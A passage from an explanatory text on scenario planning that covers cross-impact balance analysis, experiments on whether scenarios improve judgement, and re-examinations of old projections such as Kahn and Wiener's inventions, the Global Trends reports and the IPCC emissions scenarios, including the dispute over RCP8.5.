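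In larger systems the rule removes nearly all configurations. Weimer-Jehle's example of five acquaintances who influence one another's opinions has 243 configurations, of which two are consistent. His *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (2023) includes an invented country, Somewhereland, with 486 configurations, of which ten (about 2 per cent) are consistent.

Software can check every configuration, or it can start from an inconsistent one and repeatedly switch each sector to its highest-scoring factor. Starting from the busy island with cheap housing, one such step makes housing expensive and produces a consistent scenario. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the Stuttgart research group's page, offers a program called ScenarioWizard for this.

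Sometimes the switching never ends. If the island's experts decide that housing affects ferries by 3 points instead of 1, because crews have nowhere else to live, none of the eight configurations is consistent, whereas two were before. Starting from the busy island with expensive housing, the ferries become rare, the visitors leave and housing becomes cheap. The ferries then return, followed by the visitors and the high prices. This is a believable cycle of boom and decline, but a council that looked only at the list of consistent scenarios would miss it, because the list would be empty.

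### Testing the climate panel's storylines

In 2000 the IPCC published forty scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. They were grouped into four storylines, which combined the possible outcomes of two uncertainties: whether the world became more integrated or more regional, and whether it prioritised economic growth or the environment. The writers relied on their own judgement to make each storyline consistent.

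Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler tested the IPCC's four storylines with cross-impact balances in 2012. They scored how the main elements, such as population and income, influence one another, and used software to rank the possible combinations by consistency. The storylines varied widely in consistency. They also found that the IPCC's set contained too few scenarios of highly carbon-intensive development, in which the world keeps getting much of its energy from fuels such as coal. Weimer-Jehle's 2023 book compares the forty scenarios with the consistent ones across four classes of carbon intensity.

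The gap matters because governments and researchers used the forty scenarios widely to study the effects of climate change. If a kind of future is missing from the set, nobody calculates what that future would do to harvests or coastlines. Even a set of forty can miss kinds of future, because writers who fill in four storylines can produce many versions of the same few worlds.

Researchers later applied the method to the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a newer set of climate scenarios, while they were still in development. The analysis showed effects that are easy to miss when energy models leave out social conditions such as the quality of government.

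The finding about missing scenarios is more secure than the ranking of the storylines, because anyone can count how many of the forty scenarios describe carbon-intensive growth. The ranking depends on the scores, and whoever wrote a low-scoring storyline could reasonably dispute them. Neither finding shows which path emissions would take, since only measurements could settle that.

### Why a consistent future need not be a likely one

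A consistent scenario agrees with the experts' picture of how the world works, and that picture may be wrong or incomplete. If the island council builds 200 homes for local people, the island could have many visitors, frequent ferries and cheap housing. The analysis ruled out this combination because the matrix had no sector for house-building. Weimer-Jehle's 2023 book lists among the method's limitations that it studies "mental models of reality" and not reality itself.

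The rule also favours situations that have settled. When a new ferry service opens, visitors may arrive within weeks while house prices take years to catch up. During those years the island's state counts as inconsistent under the rule, but the council still has to govern it. Real countries can be in such states too, as Indonesia probably was when it had an economic collapse and a free election together.

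Some consistent scenarios are unlikely. In one of the two consistent scenarios in Weimer-Jehle's example, all five acquaintances are indifferent to the question they are discussing. It qualifies because people without opinions put little pressure on one another and ties count as consistent. Being one of only two consistent scenarios doesn't make it 50% likely.

Leaving out inconsistent futures is particularly dangerous when estimating a risk. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* argues that such estimates should err on the high side, which makes cross-impact methods without probabilities a problem. For example, suppose a dam fails in only one configuration, which has a 2 per cent chance. If the analysis discards that configuration as inconsistent, the estimated risk falls to zero.

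Before planners trust the software's rejection of certain futures, they can check the method by scoring the present. Coyle required an array to contain today's situation, and a cross-impact matrix should also account for it. If the present scores as inconsistent, either the scores are wrong or the system is still changing. In either case, planners have good reason to keep some of the rejected futures.

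### How practitioners answer the objection

One answer is to relax the rule. Weimer-Jehle's book describes a matrix for the oil price with three fully consistent scenarios, in which some factors never appear. He suggests accepting scenarios with a small inconsistency, or looking in the scores for the cause of the gap. Accepting a small inconsistency makes sense because a difference of one point may be within the experts' margin of error. It would still exclude the busy island with cheap housing, which falls short by 6 points. A council that relaxed the rule enough to include that scenario would also accept most of the other configurations.

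Another answer is to add surprises deliberately. The book adds a global economic crisis to the Somewhereland matrix and calculates which scenarios are consistent under it. This works well for shocks that somebody has thought of. Experts who disagree can also keep separate matrices, so the analyst can see which scenarios depend on whose opinion and minority views aren't averaged away.

Weimer-Jehle also proved that a matrix of this kind can represent any system with a finite number of states, if the analyst adds enough extra sectors. This answers the complaint that pairs cannot capture effects involving three or more conditions at once. But the analyst must already understand the system to know which sectors to add, so the proof does not help analysts foresee surprises.

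Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, keep every scenario. Their method turns experts' statements about influences into probabilities for all possible combinations, and they applied it in a study for the Finnish Defence Forces. An odd future gets a low probability instead of being discarded, which makes this the best of these answers for estimating risk. But experts again have to supply numbers that they may have no good basis for, a difficulty that Shell's planners and Weimer-Jehle had tried to avoid.

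### Applications in 2026

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) applies cross-impact balances to Germany's energy system from 2025 to 2050, using a language model to simulate the expert panel. It covers 15 sectors with three factors each, which gives 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, configurations. Scoring every influence takes 1,890 judgements (15 × 14 ordered pairs of sectors, with nine scores per pair). A human panel would need almost 32 hours at one minute per judgement.

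Ross and Ross added time to the method. Their program moved through the period in five-year steps and looked for a stable configuration at each. It also varied the scores at random, with larger variations where the panel had been less confident and in later years, and added further shocks. It ran 10,000 times, producing one possible path per run. *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans* (2023) had also tried to carry the method across several periods. Such paths give cross-impact balances something like the futures tree that Ritchey's method lacks, though a program generates them and nobody has to explain each step.

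A second simulated panel, made up of stakeholders such as industry and civil society, selected one path as the best compromise. In that path, German climate policy becomes strict in 2045 and public acceptance falls in the last five years, with no explanation except that the program drew both changes at random. The simulated experts had allowed such random changes in these two sectors between periods. Someone writing the story would still have to invent causes, such as an election or a protest movement. Ross and Ross warn that consistent scores do not guarantee a coherent narrative.

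The share of the 10,000 paths that reach net-zero emissions rises as 2050 approaches. Ross and Ross attribute this trend to the simulated experts' judgements about how policy, renewable energy and the grid affect emissions, so the share should not be read as the probability that Germany will reach net zero. If those judgements are too optimistic, running the program more times will not correct the error.

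The random shocks only partly answer the objection about surprises. They show whether a scenario survives small errors in the scores, and they sometimes tip the system from one state into another. Ross and Ross acknowledge that the shocks do not model a real break, in which the influences themselves change, and that modelling one would require fundamental changes to the method. For instance, a war that cut off gas supplies could alter all at once how prices, policy and public opinion affect one another.

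The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a more ambitious use. The institute, a Canadian research centre, treats each major global system as a sector in a model of how crises combine, and uses the method to look for possible stable futures. The assumption that influences stay the same is especially risky in such a model, because much of what it has to explain is sudden breaks.

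## Does scenario planning improve judgement? Experiments and reviews, 1987 to 2026

Scenario planners have long claimed that their work makes people less sure of any one future and better prepared for others. Kahn, Wack and Coyle judged this mainly from their own experience. Since the late 1980s a few researchers have tested it, mostly on students. They have compared people's answers before and after a scenario exercise, or people who used scenarios with people who did not.

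### Forecast accuracy and overconfidence

In 1987 the marketing researchers Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol tested whether multiple scenarios helped people forecast sales and found no improvement in accuracy. Many planners would reply that scenarios are not meant to improve a single forecast. They more often claim that scenarios cure overconfidence.

Researchers usually measure overconfidence by asking people for ranges they are 90 per cent sure contain the true figure. Someone who judges uncertainty well should be right about nine times in ten. Most people give ranges that are too narrow, so they are right much less often.

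In 1993 Schoemaker, an American management scholar, reported two experiments in which MBA students picked a strategic issue and estimated ranges for related figures, such as a profit margin or market share. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, note that the experiments had no control group. The students might have widened their ranges after an hour of thinking about the issue in any other way.

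Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group and got what looks like the opposite result. Psychology undergraduates forecast variables such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago five decades ahead. Those who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than the control group.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the control group may explain the difference, or that the MBA students knew more about their subject. The two studies may also have measured different things. A student who has read three stories about Chicago may feel she understands its murder rate better, and so trust her best estimate more, while also accepting that the rate could rise or fall further than she had thought.

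Neither result shows that anyone's judgement improved. Wider ranges are better only if the old ones were too narrow, and nobody can check that until the true figures are known, which for Kuhn and Sniezek's forecasts will be in about 2046.

### Framing bias and company profits

Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied a different weakness, framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described in another way. For example, more patients may agree to an operation if the surgeon tells them that 90 per cent survive than if she tells them that 10 per cent die. Meissner and Wulf randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario process, part of one, or a control group. Scenario use reduced framing bias and raised the students' ratings of their own decisions.

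Random assignment to groups makes the finding on framing fairly strong evidence, at least for students. The ratings are weaker evidence, because people who put more work into a decision may rate it more highly regardless of its quality.

Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) studied whole companies in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. Companies that used scenarios had higher profits and returns on capital. However, Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to take up scenario planning. A water company with a surplus can afford a planning department that a struggling one might cut. Researchers could better separate the two explanations by following companies from before they adopted scenarios until several years afterwards, and comparing them with similar companies that never did. Shell's claimed gains raise the same problem, and they come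 from only one company.

### Transport experts and thirty-year investments

Phadnis and colleagues ran the most realistic tests, with people who plan and use freight transport for a living, including company owners, transport executives and government planners. They held one-day workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency in the United States. Each wanted advice on what to build for the next thirty years, such as highways, railway lines and port facilities.

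The researchers had already written four scenarios with the two-axis method. They randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, balancing the groups by type of employer. In the morning, the experts discussed their own scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, they heard about the other three. The experts answered the same questionnaire before the exercise, after discussing their own scenario and after hearing about the rest.

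Average confidence hardly changed. At the port, where experts gave 285 pairs of answers about 15 investments, it was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent after. At the state department, which assessed 16 investments, the spread of answers across four levels of confidence did not change significantly. But individual experts changed their recommendation, or their confidence in it, in 55 per cent of cases at the state department and 69 per cent at the port.

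Some of those changes may mean little. People often answer the same question slightly differently a few days later, and a finer scale records smaller changes. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and the state department's had four. The workshops had no control group, because the agencies needed everybody's advice, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed without scenarios.

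The direction of the changes is more informative. These are the answers that changed at the port after experts had worked with one scenario:

| Group's verdict on the investment in that scenario | Changed answers | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 63% | 37% |
| Wasteful | 70 | 31% | 69% |
| Neither | 156 | 48% | 52% |

Experts therefore tended to move towards investments that suited their scenario, although the researchers had assigned it at random. Some may only have wanted to be consistent, because they had voted on the same investments shortly before. Those who were certain at the start changed their answers about half as often as the rest.

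At the federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in each of 13 types of infrastructure. They picked the least flexible strategy, paying for specific projects, in 65 per cent of their answers before the workshop and 50 per cent afterwards. They picked a more flexible strategy in 12 per cent of answers before and 23 per cent afterwards. Phadnis and colleagues conclude that using several scenarios makes people prefer flexibility.

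That is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them. The least flexible strategy lost 53 answers, and four experts could account for 52 of those by changing all their answers. The questionnaire also pointed out which strategies were more flexible, and workshops of this kind included a discussion of which investments were useful in most scenarios. A control group that spent the day discussing flexibility without any scenarios might have changed its answers just as much.

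### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Yet the story can feel more believable than a bare statement of how it ends, because each step sounds likely and seems to explain the next.

The whole story may be more likely than 11 per cent if some steps cause others, as when a drought leads to a power shortage and the shortage leads to factory closures. But it can never be more likely than its least likely step, which here is 80 per cent. Adding a detail can only lower a story's probability or leave it unchanged.

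In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman called Linda who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

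Working through a set of scenarios can also lead people to give probabilities that add up to more than one. Philip Tetlock reported this result in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), from exercises in which specialists considered detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. "Foxes", his term for experts who drew on many different ideas, were more prone to the error than "hedgehogs", who relied on one big theory. Foxes may have found it easier to imagine how each outcome could come about.

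For example, an analyst starts with a 30 per cent chance that a province will leave its country and a 70 per cent chance that it will stay. She then writes three stories in which it leaves, one after a recession, one after a court ruling and one after a quarrel over oil. Each now seems quite possible, so she gives them 20, 15 and 15 per cent. Leaving now has a 50 per cent chance and staying still has 70, so her total is 120 per cent.

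She could divide each percentage by 1.2 to bring the total back to 100. The chance of leaving would then be about 42 per cent, up from 30, though she has learned nothing new about the province. If she had written three stories about staying instead, the chance of leaving would probably have fallen, so her answer depends partly on which outcome she chose to describe in detail.

Schoemaker thought that planners could make use of this weakness. If people are too sure of the future they expect, and vivid stories make other futures seem likelier than they are, then one bias may offset the other. But the two errors may not be the same size. An analyst who was only slightly overconfident could end up taking remote dangers too seriously, and someone who already gave sensible ranges would make worse estimates.

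### Whether scenarios can do without probabilities

Tetlock and Scoblic note in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021) that scenario planners deal in plausibility, not probability. Planners would therefore object that scenarios should not be faulted if Tetlock's experts gave figures that broke the rules of probability.

The objection is sound for some uses of scenarios. A city can test whether its water supply would survive each of four droughts without estimating how likely any of them is. If one plan would protect the supply in all four at little extra cost, the city does not need the probabilities. But if protection against the worst drought would require a reservoir that costs as much as ten schools, the city has to consider how likely that drought is.

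It also matters whether readers keep plausibility and probability apart. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this with 264 graduates recruited online and paid £3 each. Participants saw diagrams of the forces that might affect house prices in the United Kingdom and deaths from COVID-19 in England, then gave a high and a low figure for each outcome. The researchers asked one group for "surprising" values, another for "plausible" ones and a third for "probable" ones.

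Half the participants saw a simple diagram for house prices and half a complex one. From a starting price of £264,244, the average answers with the simple diagram were:

| Wording | Low price | High price | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £191,500 | £365,800 | £174,300 |
| Plausible | £215,700 | £315,800 | £100,100 |
| Probable | £232,500 | £298,900 | £66,400 |

The published table labels the low and high figures as distances from the starting price, but they match the ranges only if they are prices.

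Researchers often express the size of an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by the typical spread of answers within them. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For house prices with both diagrams combined, asking for "surprising" values widened the range, with an effect size of 0.66 compared with "plausible" and 0.85 compared with "probable". The difference between "plausible" and "probable" was only 0.27, and with the complex diagram "plausible" produced a slightly narrower average range than "probable".

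The COVID-19 results are less convincing. The effects of "surprising" were smaller, at 0.29 and 0.33, and seem to depend on a few very large answers. With the simple diagram, the average range was about 39,900 deaths a month for "surprising" and 4,000 for "plausible", but the standard deviation for "surprising" was over 124,000. With the complex diagram, "surprising" gave a slightly narrower range than "plausible".

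The evidence only partly supports Derbyshire and colleagues' conclusion that people treat "plausible" much like "probable". The ranges participants gave for house prices differed significantly between the two words, and finding no difference for COVID-19 does not prove that there was none. When participants rated statements about what the words meant, those asked about "plausible" distinguished a coherent story from a likely one. They seem to have understood the distinction but made little use of it when choosing numbers.

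The forecasts also looked only six months to a year ahead. People thinking about 2050 might rely on the past less because they know that more can change, or rely on it more because they have no other evidence.

In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, participants forecast demand for products and the level of a stock market index, assuming that a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Their forecasts should have depended only on the scenario they were told to assume, but they also depended on whether participants had seen the opposite one. A planner who shows managers a boom and a slump together may therefore get different forecasts for the slump than one who shows them the slump alone.

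Similarly, the port experts in Phadnis and colleagues' study tended to shift their advice about real investments towards their assigned scenario, even though nobody had told them it was likely. Leaving out probabilities doesn't stop people from treating a story as evidence about what will happen, and its only effect may be to keep them from noticing how much weight they have given the story.

### What the reviews found

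In the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), four researchers from RAND and its European branch reviewed 52 sources and found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people often make about scenarios. Phelps and colleagues' study was the only one they identified that measured the effect on an organisation's performance. The sources included typologies, theoretical papers and descriptions of methods, so not all 52 provided evidence about whether scenarios work.

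Some of the studies reported benefits to individuals. In one, people rated their own skills in strategic conversation more highly after taking part in a scenario project. In another, managers and other participants at workshops for a California water agency came to understand the challenges of climate change better and changed their views on how to respond. Both results are encouraging, but the first relies on participants' ratings of their own skills.

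The review also covers how scenario exercises go wrong. Managers may reject a scenario that describes a threat they can do nothing about. At a Dutch planning institute, the team never agreed on what the two axes of its matrix meant. Observers identified three contradictory interpretations, and the team later published several reports that treated the axes differently.

Scenarios often left out surprises, although planners value scenarios for including them. One analysis of 20 American national security studies found that they mostly extended the concerns of their time. Another covered 22 scenario studies, of which 11 included sudden breaks. Ten of those 11 came from an intuitive process, and none of the studies based on computer models included any. The sample is small, and modellers may have had different aims, but the result counts against the idea that a more systematic method finds more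 surprises.

The reviewers report a compromise from the debate over climate scenarios about when to use probabilities. Probabilities help most when the scenarios differ in a few measurable quantities and many different people will use them. They help less when the scenarios are detailed stories for a small group whose members the writers know. By that standard, a government publishing emissions scenarios should probably attach probabilities, while a company holding a workshop for ten directors may not need to.

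The reviewers found no study that checked, years later, whether organisations using scenarios had chosen more robust strategies. Goodwin and Wright (2025), in *Can Narrative-Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, still found little evidence that scenarios reduce bias in forecasting. They suggest this may be because the scenarios used in experiments were too short and because the forecasters had no part in writing them. Both explanations are reasonable, but the same limitations apply to any manager who reads a summary of somebody else's scenarios.

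Goodwin and Wright see more promise in using scenarios to explain forecasts. A story can make a forecast's assumptions visible and reveal that two of them conflict. For example, a sales forecast may assume cheap fuel while the delivery budget assumes expensive fuel. Rhyne found a similar fault in Douglas Aircraft's ten-year plan.

### The argument over experiments

Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, argued that researchers should run many more experiments. They addressed a 1977 objection from the management scholar Henry Mintzberg that a laboratory removes the complexity that shapes how real organisations behave. A scenario exercise has many stages and depends on who takes part, so its effect may not come from any single stage.

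They replied with an analogy from medicine. A patient may recover because of a drug and social support together, but doctors still test each treatment alone before testing the combination. Researchers can likewise test one stage of scenario planning without claiming to have explained the whole, then use case studies to find out how the stages work together.

They also distinguished two ways of repeating an experiment. In a direct replication, researchers copy the original as closely as possible. In a conceptual replication, they test the same idea with different people, tasks or measures. Derbyshire and colleagues prefer conceptual replication for scenario planning because no two organisations are alike. But if the results differ from the original, nobody can be sure whether the idea was wrong or the new setting changed the outcome.

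They judge that no experiment on scenario planning has been perfect, and accept that a perfect one may be impossible. It would need a random sample of real strategists, randomly assigned to use scenarios or not. If the two groups worked for the same company, they would talk to each other.

Four commentaries followed. Salo (2023), in *On the boundaries of experimental research on scenario planning*, agreed that more experiments would help but showed how quickly they grow. Suppose researchers want to compare:

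- few scenarios with many
- numerical with verbal descriptions of uncertainty
- students with experienced managers
- strangers with close colleagues

This makes 2⁴, or 16, combinations. With groups of five, the researchers need 80 people to observe each combination once, and they need several observations of each to reach a statistical conclusion. They also can't use anyone twice, because people who have been through one scenario exercise will approach the next differently.

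Salo added that the value of scenarios depends on what happens afterwards. In a stable industry, an exercise could change everyone's thinking and still be a waste of time. Without an oil crisis in the 1970s, Shell's scenarios would probably be much less famous.

Derbyshire and colleagues had written that Phadnis and colleagues failed to replicate Schoemaker's 1993 findings, and had taken this as evidence against the conjunction fallacy as the reason scenarios work. In his reply, *Exploring scenario planning through controlled experimentation*, Schoemaker accused Derbyshire and colleagues of falsely claiming that the Phadnis study had reported opposite results, and of ignoring Kuhn and Sniezek.

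In a rejoinder also called *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues answered that "did not replicate" does not mean "reported opposite results". They said they had left out Kuhn and Sniezek because they were saving the subject for another paper. They also complained that Schoemaker's 1993 article gave too little detail for other researchers to see how their own studies differed from it.

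They are right about the wording, but Schoemaker has the stronger argument about the evidence. Phadnis and colleagues measured confidence in recommendations about roads and ports, whereas Schoemaker had measured the width of ranges, and they did not test the conjunction fallacy. Their experts read finished scenarios and did not write any, although Derbyshire and colleagues describe writing narratives as a feature of both studies. The Phadnis study is therefore weak evidence either way about why Schoemaker's students widened their ranges.

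The other two commentaries were milder. Rowland and Spaniol worried that a push for experiments could divide the field. Derbyshire and colleagues replied that the field might benefit from more disagreement. Phadnis recommended field experiments, in which real planners work on real decisions, as a practical way to make the results apply outside the laboratory.

In the rejoinder, Derbyshire and colleagues said they had run three controlled experiments and would report them in two papers. The 2025 article on "surprising", "plausible" and "probable" came from this project. The British Academy of Management, one of the project's funders, summarised the other main result in *The effect of scenario planning on individuals' perceptions of uncertain futures*. The team tested for a conjunction fallacy effect in randomised trials and found no evidence of one. They now think any increase in people's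 sense of uncertainty is more likely to come from structured group discussion of uncomfortable subjects.

The summary includes no sample sizes or measurements for the conjunction test, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test would have detected a modest effect. The suggestion about group discussion is also untested. Researchers could test it by giving one group scenarios and another group an equally long, structured discussion of the same threats without stories.

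### What this means for field anomaly relaxation

The best-supported effect is that studying a scenario changes people's minds about particular decisions, usually in the direction of that scenario. There is some evidence that scenarios reduce framing bias and make people favour flexible plans, and that asking for surprising values widens the ranges people estimate. The studies' findings on confidence conflict. None of the studies shows that scenarios make forecasts more accurate or cause companies to do better.

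No experiment described here tested field anomaly relaxation (FAR). Phadnis and colleagues used scenarios built on two axes, and Derbyshire and colleagues tested one stage of intuitive logics. Coyle's trials of FAR in the 1990s had no comparison group.

Salo suspects that formal methods would be easier to study than intuitive ones because they depend less on how well a particular group works together. FAR has definite steps and leaves a written record, which should make it easier to study. But at Coyle's figure of 20 person-weeks per cycle, running each of Salo's 16 combinations once would take one person more than six years.

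Researchers could start with the pairwise filter, which one person can work through in little more than a day. They could take an array for a past decade and replace the names of countries so that participants don't recognise the events. Half the participants would judge whether each pair is "plausible", and the other half whether it is "possible, even if surprising". The researchers could then count how often each group struck out pairs that had occurred.

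With seven sectors (21 pairs) and random errors, even cutting the share of possible pairs that planners wrongly reject from 2 to 1 per cent would raise their chance of keeping the future that happens from 65 per cent (0.98²¹) to 81 per cent (0.99²¹). The looser wording would also let more unlikely configurations through, so the researchers would have to count those too.

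## Old projections compared with events

An experiment can show within a day how scenarios affect the people who use them, but a thirty-year projection takes thirty years to check. Several well-known projections are now old enough, and researchers have re-examined Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's list of future inventions, a series of American intelligence reports, and the IPCC's emissions scenarios.

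### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts judge every item independently on a five-point scale:

1. a remarkable prediction that came true
2. a good prediction that came true
3. something that might happen but has not yet
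4. wrong
5. absurd ("What were they thinking?")

About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. Muehlhauser accepted these ratings without repeating the exercise. He lists business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and cheap worldwide communication among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation and a cheap defence against ballistic missiles among the worst-rated.

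An item could fail even if seven of the eight judges thought it had come true. If seven gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, its average was 2.125, which was too high to pass. This strict pass mark does not seem to have changed the total much. The futurist Andy Hines later went through the same list alone and found that 49 per cent of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000, and another 25 per cent were close.

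Albright also sorted the list into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50 per cent in any other field. Albright asks whether forces such as Moore's law made computing easier to predict. The chip industry's success with its density targets suggests that they did.

Kay (1998) argues in *The future is not what it used to be* that someone in 1966 who extended the recent pace of progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. They would have underestimated progress only in electronics. On this account, Kahn and Wiener were right about computers because they expected rapid progress almost everywhere, not because they had special insight into the field. Kay adds that some of the expected inventions that never appeared, such as automated grocery stores, were feasible but unwanted.

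Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that somebody responsible considered each of their hundred innovations very likely, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This is ambiguous, but they then listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That range runs from odds of 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, or probabilities from 17 to 83 per cent. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have given each of the original hundred a probability above 83 per cent.

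Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is zero. If Kahn and Wiener gave every innovation 90 per cent and 45 came true, they scored 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45. Someone who gave every item 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, which is much better.

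That person would still have needed the list, and writing a list in which nearly half the items come true takes some knowledge. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so it is hard to say how much knowledge it took.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts did barely better than anyone else, and people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself. Kahn and Wiener's success rate was fairly ordinary by this rough comparison.

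### The Global Trends reports

The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the American government, has published *Global Trends* about every four years since 1997. Each edition looks 15 to 20 years ahead and contains both trend forecasts and scenarios. According to its introduction, the 2021 edition projects population, the environment, economics and technology with "a reasonable degree of confidence", then adds five scenarios for 2040 that are not meant as predictions.

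The edition published in 2000 looked ahead to 2015. Near the end of that period, Pavgi, in *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015*, compared some of its claims about conflict with events. Two did well and two did badly:

| Claim made in 2000 | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China's military rise would start to disrupt American power in Asia | 2015 | Broadly right |
| Terrorism would move from state sponsors to loose international networks that used information technology | 2015 | Right: al-Qaeda attacked the United States in 2001, and Islamic State held much of Iraq and Syria by 2014 |
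| North Korea could deploy several Taepo Dong-2 long-range missiles | 2005 | It had tested the missile but still not deployed it by late 2014 |
| Iraq could test a missile able to reach the United States, or develop a nuclear weapon | 2015 | Investigators found no active weapons programme after the 2003 invasion |

The two failed projections count as failures only if "could" means "probably will". The council wrote that Iraq could test such a missile "under some scenarios", and no later event could prove this wrong. The successful projections are also vague, because the council did not say how much disruption would count.

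All four claims are trend forecasts. The same edition also contained four scenarios, including one in which globalisation benefits most people and another in which it benefits mainly an elite. Someone checking in 2015 could have found good evidence for both, so the scenarios were much harder to fault than the forecasts.

Before writing the 2030 edition of Global Trends, the National Intelligence Council commissioned academics to review the first four editions for persistent biases and strengths. The council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works* summarises their findings but gives no numerical score. The reviewers found that the reports had the main directions right ("China up, Russia down"), but that China's power had consistently grown faster than expected. They also thought the council had generally underestimated how fast things change, had assumed that the United States would stay at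 the centre of world affairs, and had paid too little attention to crises in every edition except the one for 2025.

Gregory Treverton, who chaired the council when 2015 arrived, reached a similar verdict on the edition for that year. In *Lessons in Thinking about the Future* (Treverton, 2021), he judges that it did "pretty well" but relied too much on straight-line projection, at a time when globalisation looked rosy. This fits the reviewers' complaint about speed, because straight-line projection underestimates compound growth. An economy growing by 10 per cent a year is more than four times as large after 15 years, but a straight line based on the first year's increase would put it at only two and a half times as large.

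Treverton also credits the 2020 edition with describing, as a possibility, almost exactly what happened in the COVID-19 pandemic. The council gave no probability, so this shows that the edition covered the right risk, not that it forecast accurately. The council published that edition in December 2004, the year after the SARS epidemic, when a pandemic was an obvious risk to include.

These verdicts come largely from the council itself or from people who worked for it. In *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (2022), James Wirtz, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, and Roger George, a former CIA analyst, examine the 2025 edition's forecasts and conclude that several analytical biases shaped the edition. They also complain that scholars and intelligence officers have spent little time studying what makes such estimates accurate or why they miss important developments.

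### Emissions scenarios and measured emissions

The IPCC's scenarios are easier to check because they contain numbers and scientists measure the outcome every year. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) compared four generations of scenarios with carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry since 1990. These emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year, from 22.7 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 36.7 billion in 2018.

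| Scenarios first published | Where measured emissions fell |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Above the whole range after 2000 |
| 1992 | Inside the range, near the middle |
| 2000 | Inside the range, close to the sustainability scenarios |
| 2010s | Inside the range, but near the bottom for growth since 2010 |

The 1990 set narrowly failed on coverage. Its highest scenario had emissions growing by 1.7 per cent a year from 1985 to 2020, and they actually grew by 1.8 per cent, a difference that adds up to between 3 and 4 per cent over 35 years. This scenario would have been an excellent forecast, but the set included nothing higher, as the IPCC's later sets did.

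The good match for the world as a whole was also partly due to errors that cancelled out. Emissions in the richer countries of the OECD grew more slowly than in the scenarios published in 2000, while emissions elsewhere grew faster than in either the 1992 or the 2000 set. In the 1992 scenarios, energy from non-fossil sources grew by 2.8 to 4.9 per cent a year, but it actually grew by only 1.7 per cent. *Carbon dioxide emission-intensity in climate projections*, a 2017 comparison covering population and income as well as emissions, found that no single storyline matched the 1990s and 2000s best.

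Emissions have since grown more slowly. If they had kept growing by 1.7 per cent a year after 2018, they would have reached about 42 billion tonnes in 2026. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the year's total at 38.2 billion, 0.4 per cent less than in 2025. The project's researchers attribute the fall partly to solar and wind power and partly to an oil shock caused by conflict in Iran, so the fall may not last.

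### The dispute over the highest pathway

The most contested scenario is RCP8.5, a pathway published in 2011 in which coal use grows fivefold by 2100 and carbon dioxide emissions triple. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain that researchers chose it to represent the high end of scenarios without climate policy, around the 90th percentile of those available. But many people presented it as "business as usual", meaning the most likely future if governments did nothing.

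A pathway's place in the top tenth of published scenarios does not mean it has a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, a 2024 paper, explains that the ranked scenarios were never meant to be equally likely. If modellers published another hundred low scenarios, RCP8.5 would move into the top few per cent, but the chance of the world following it would not change.

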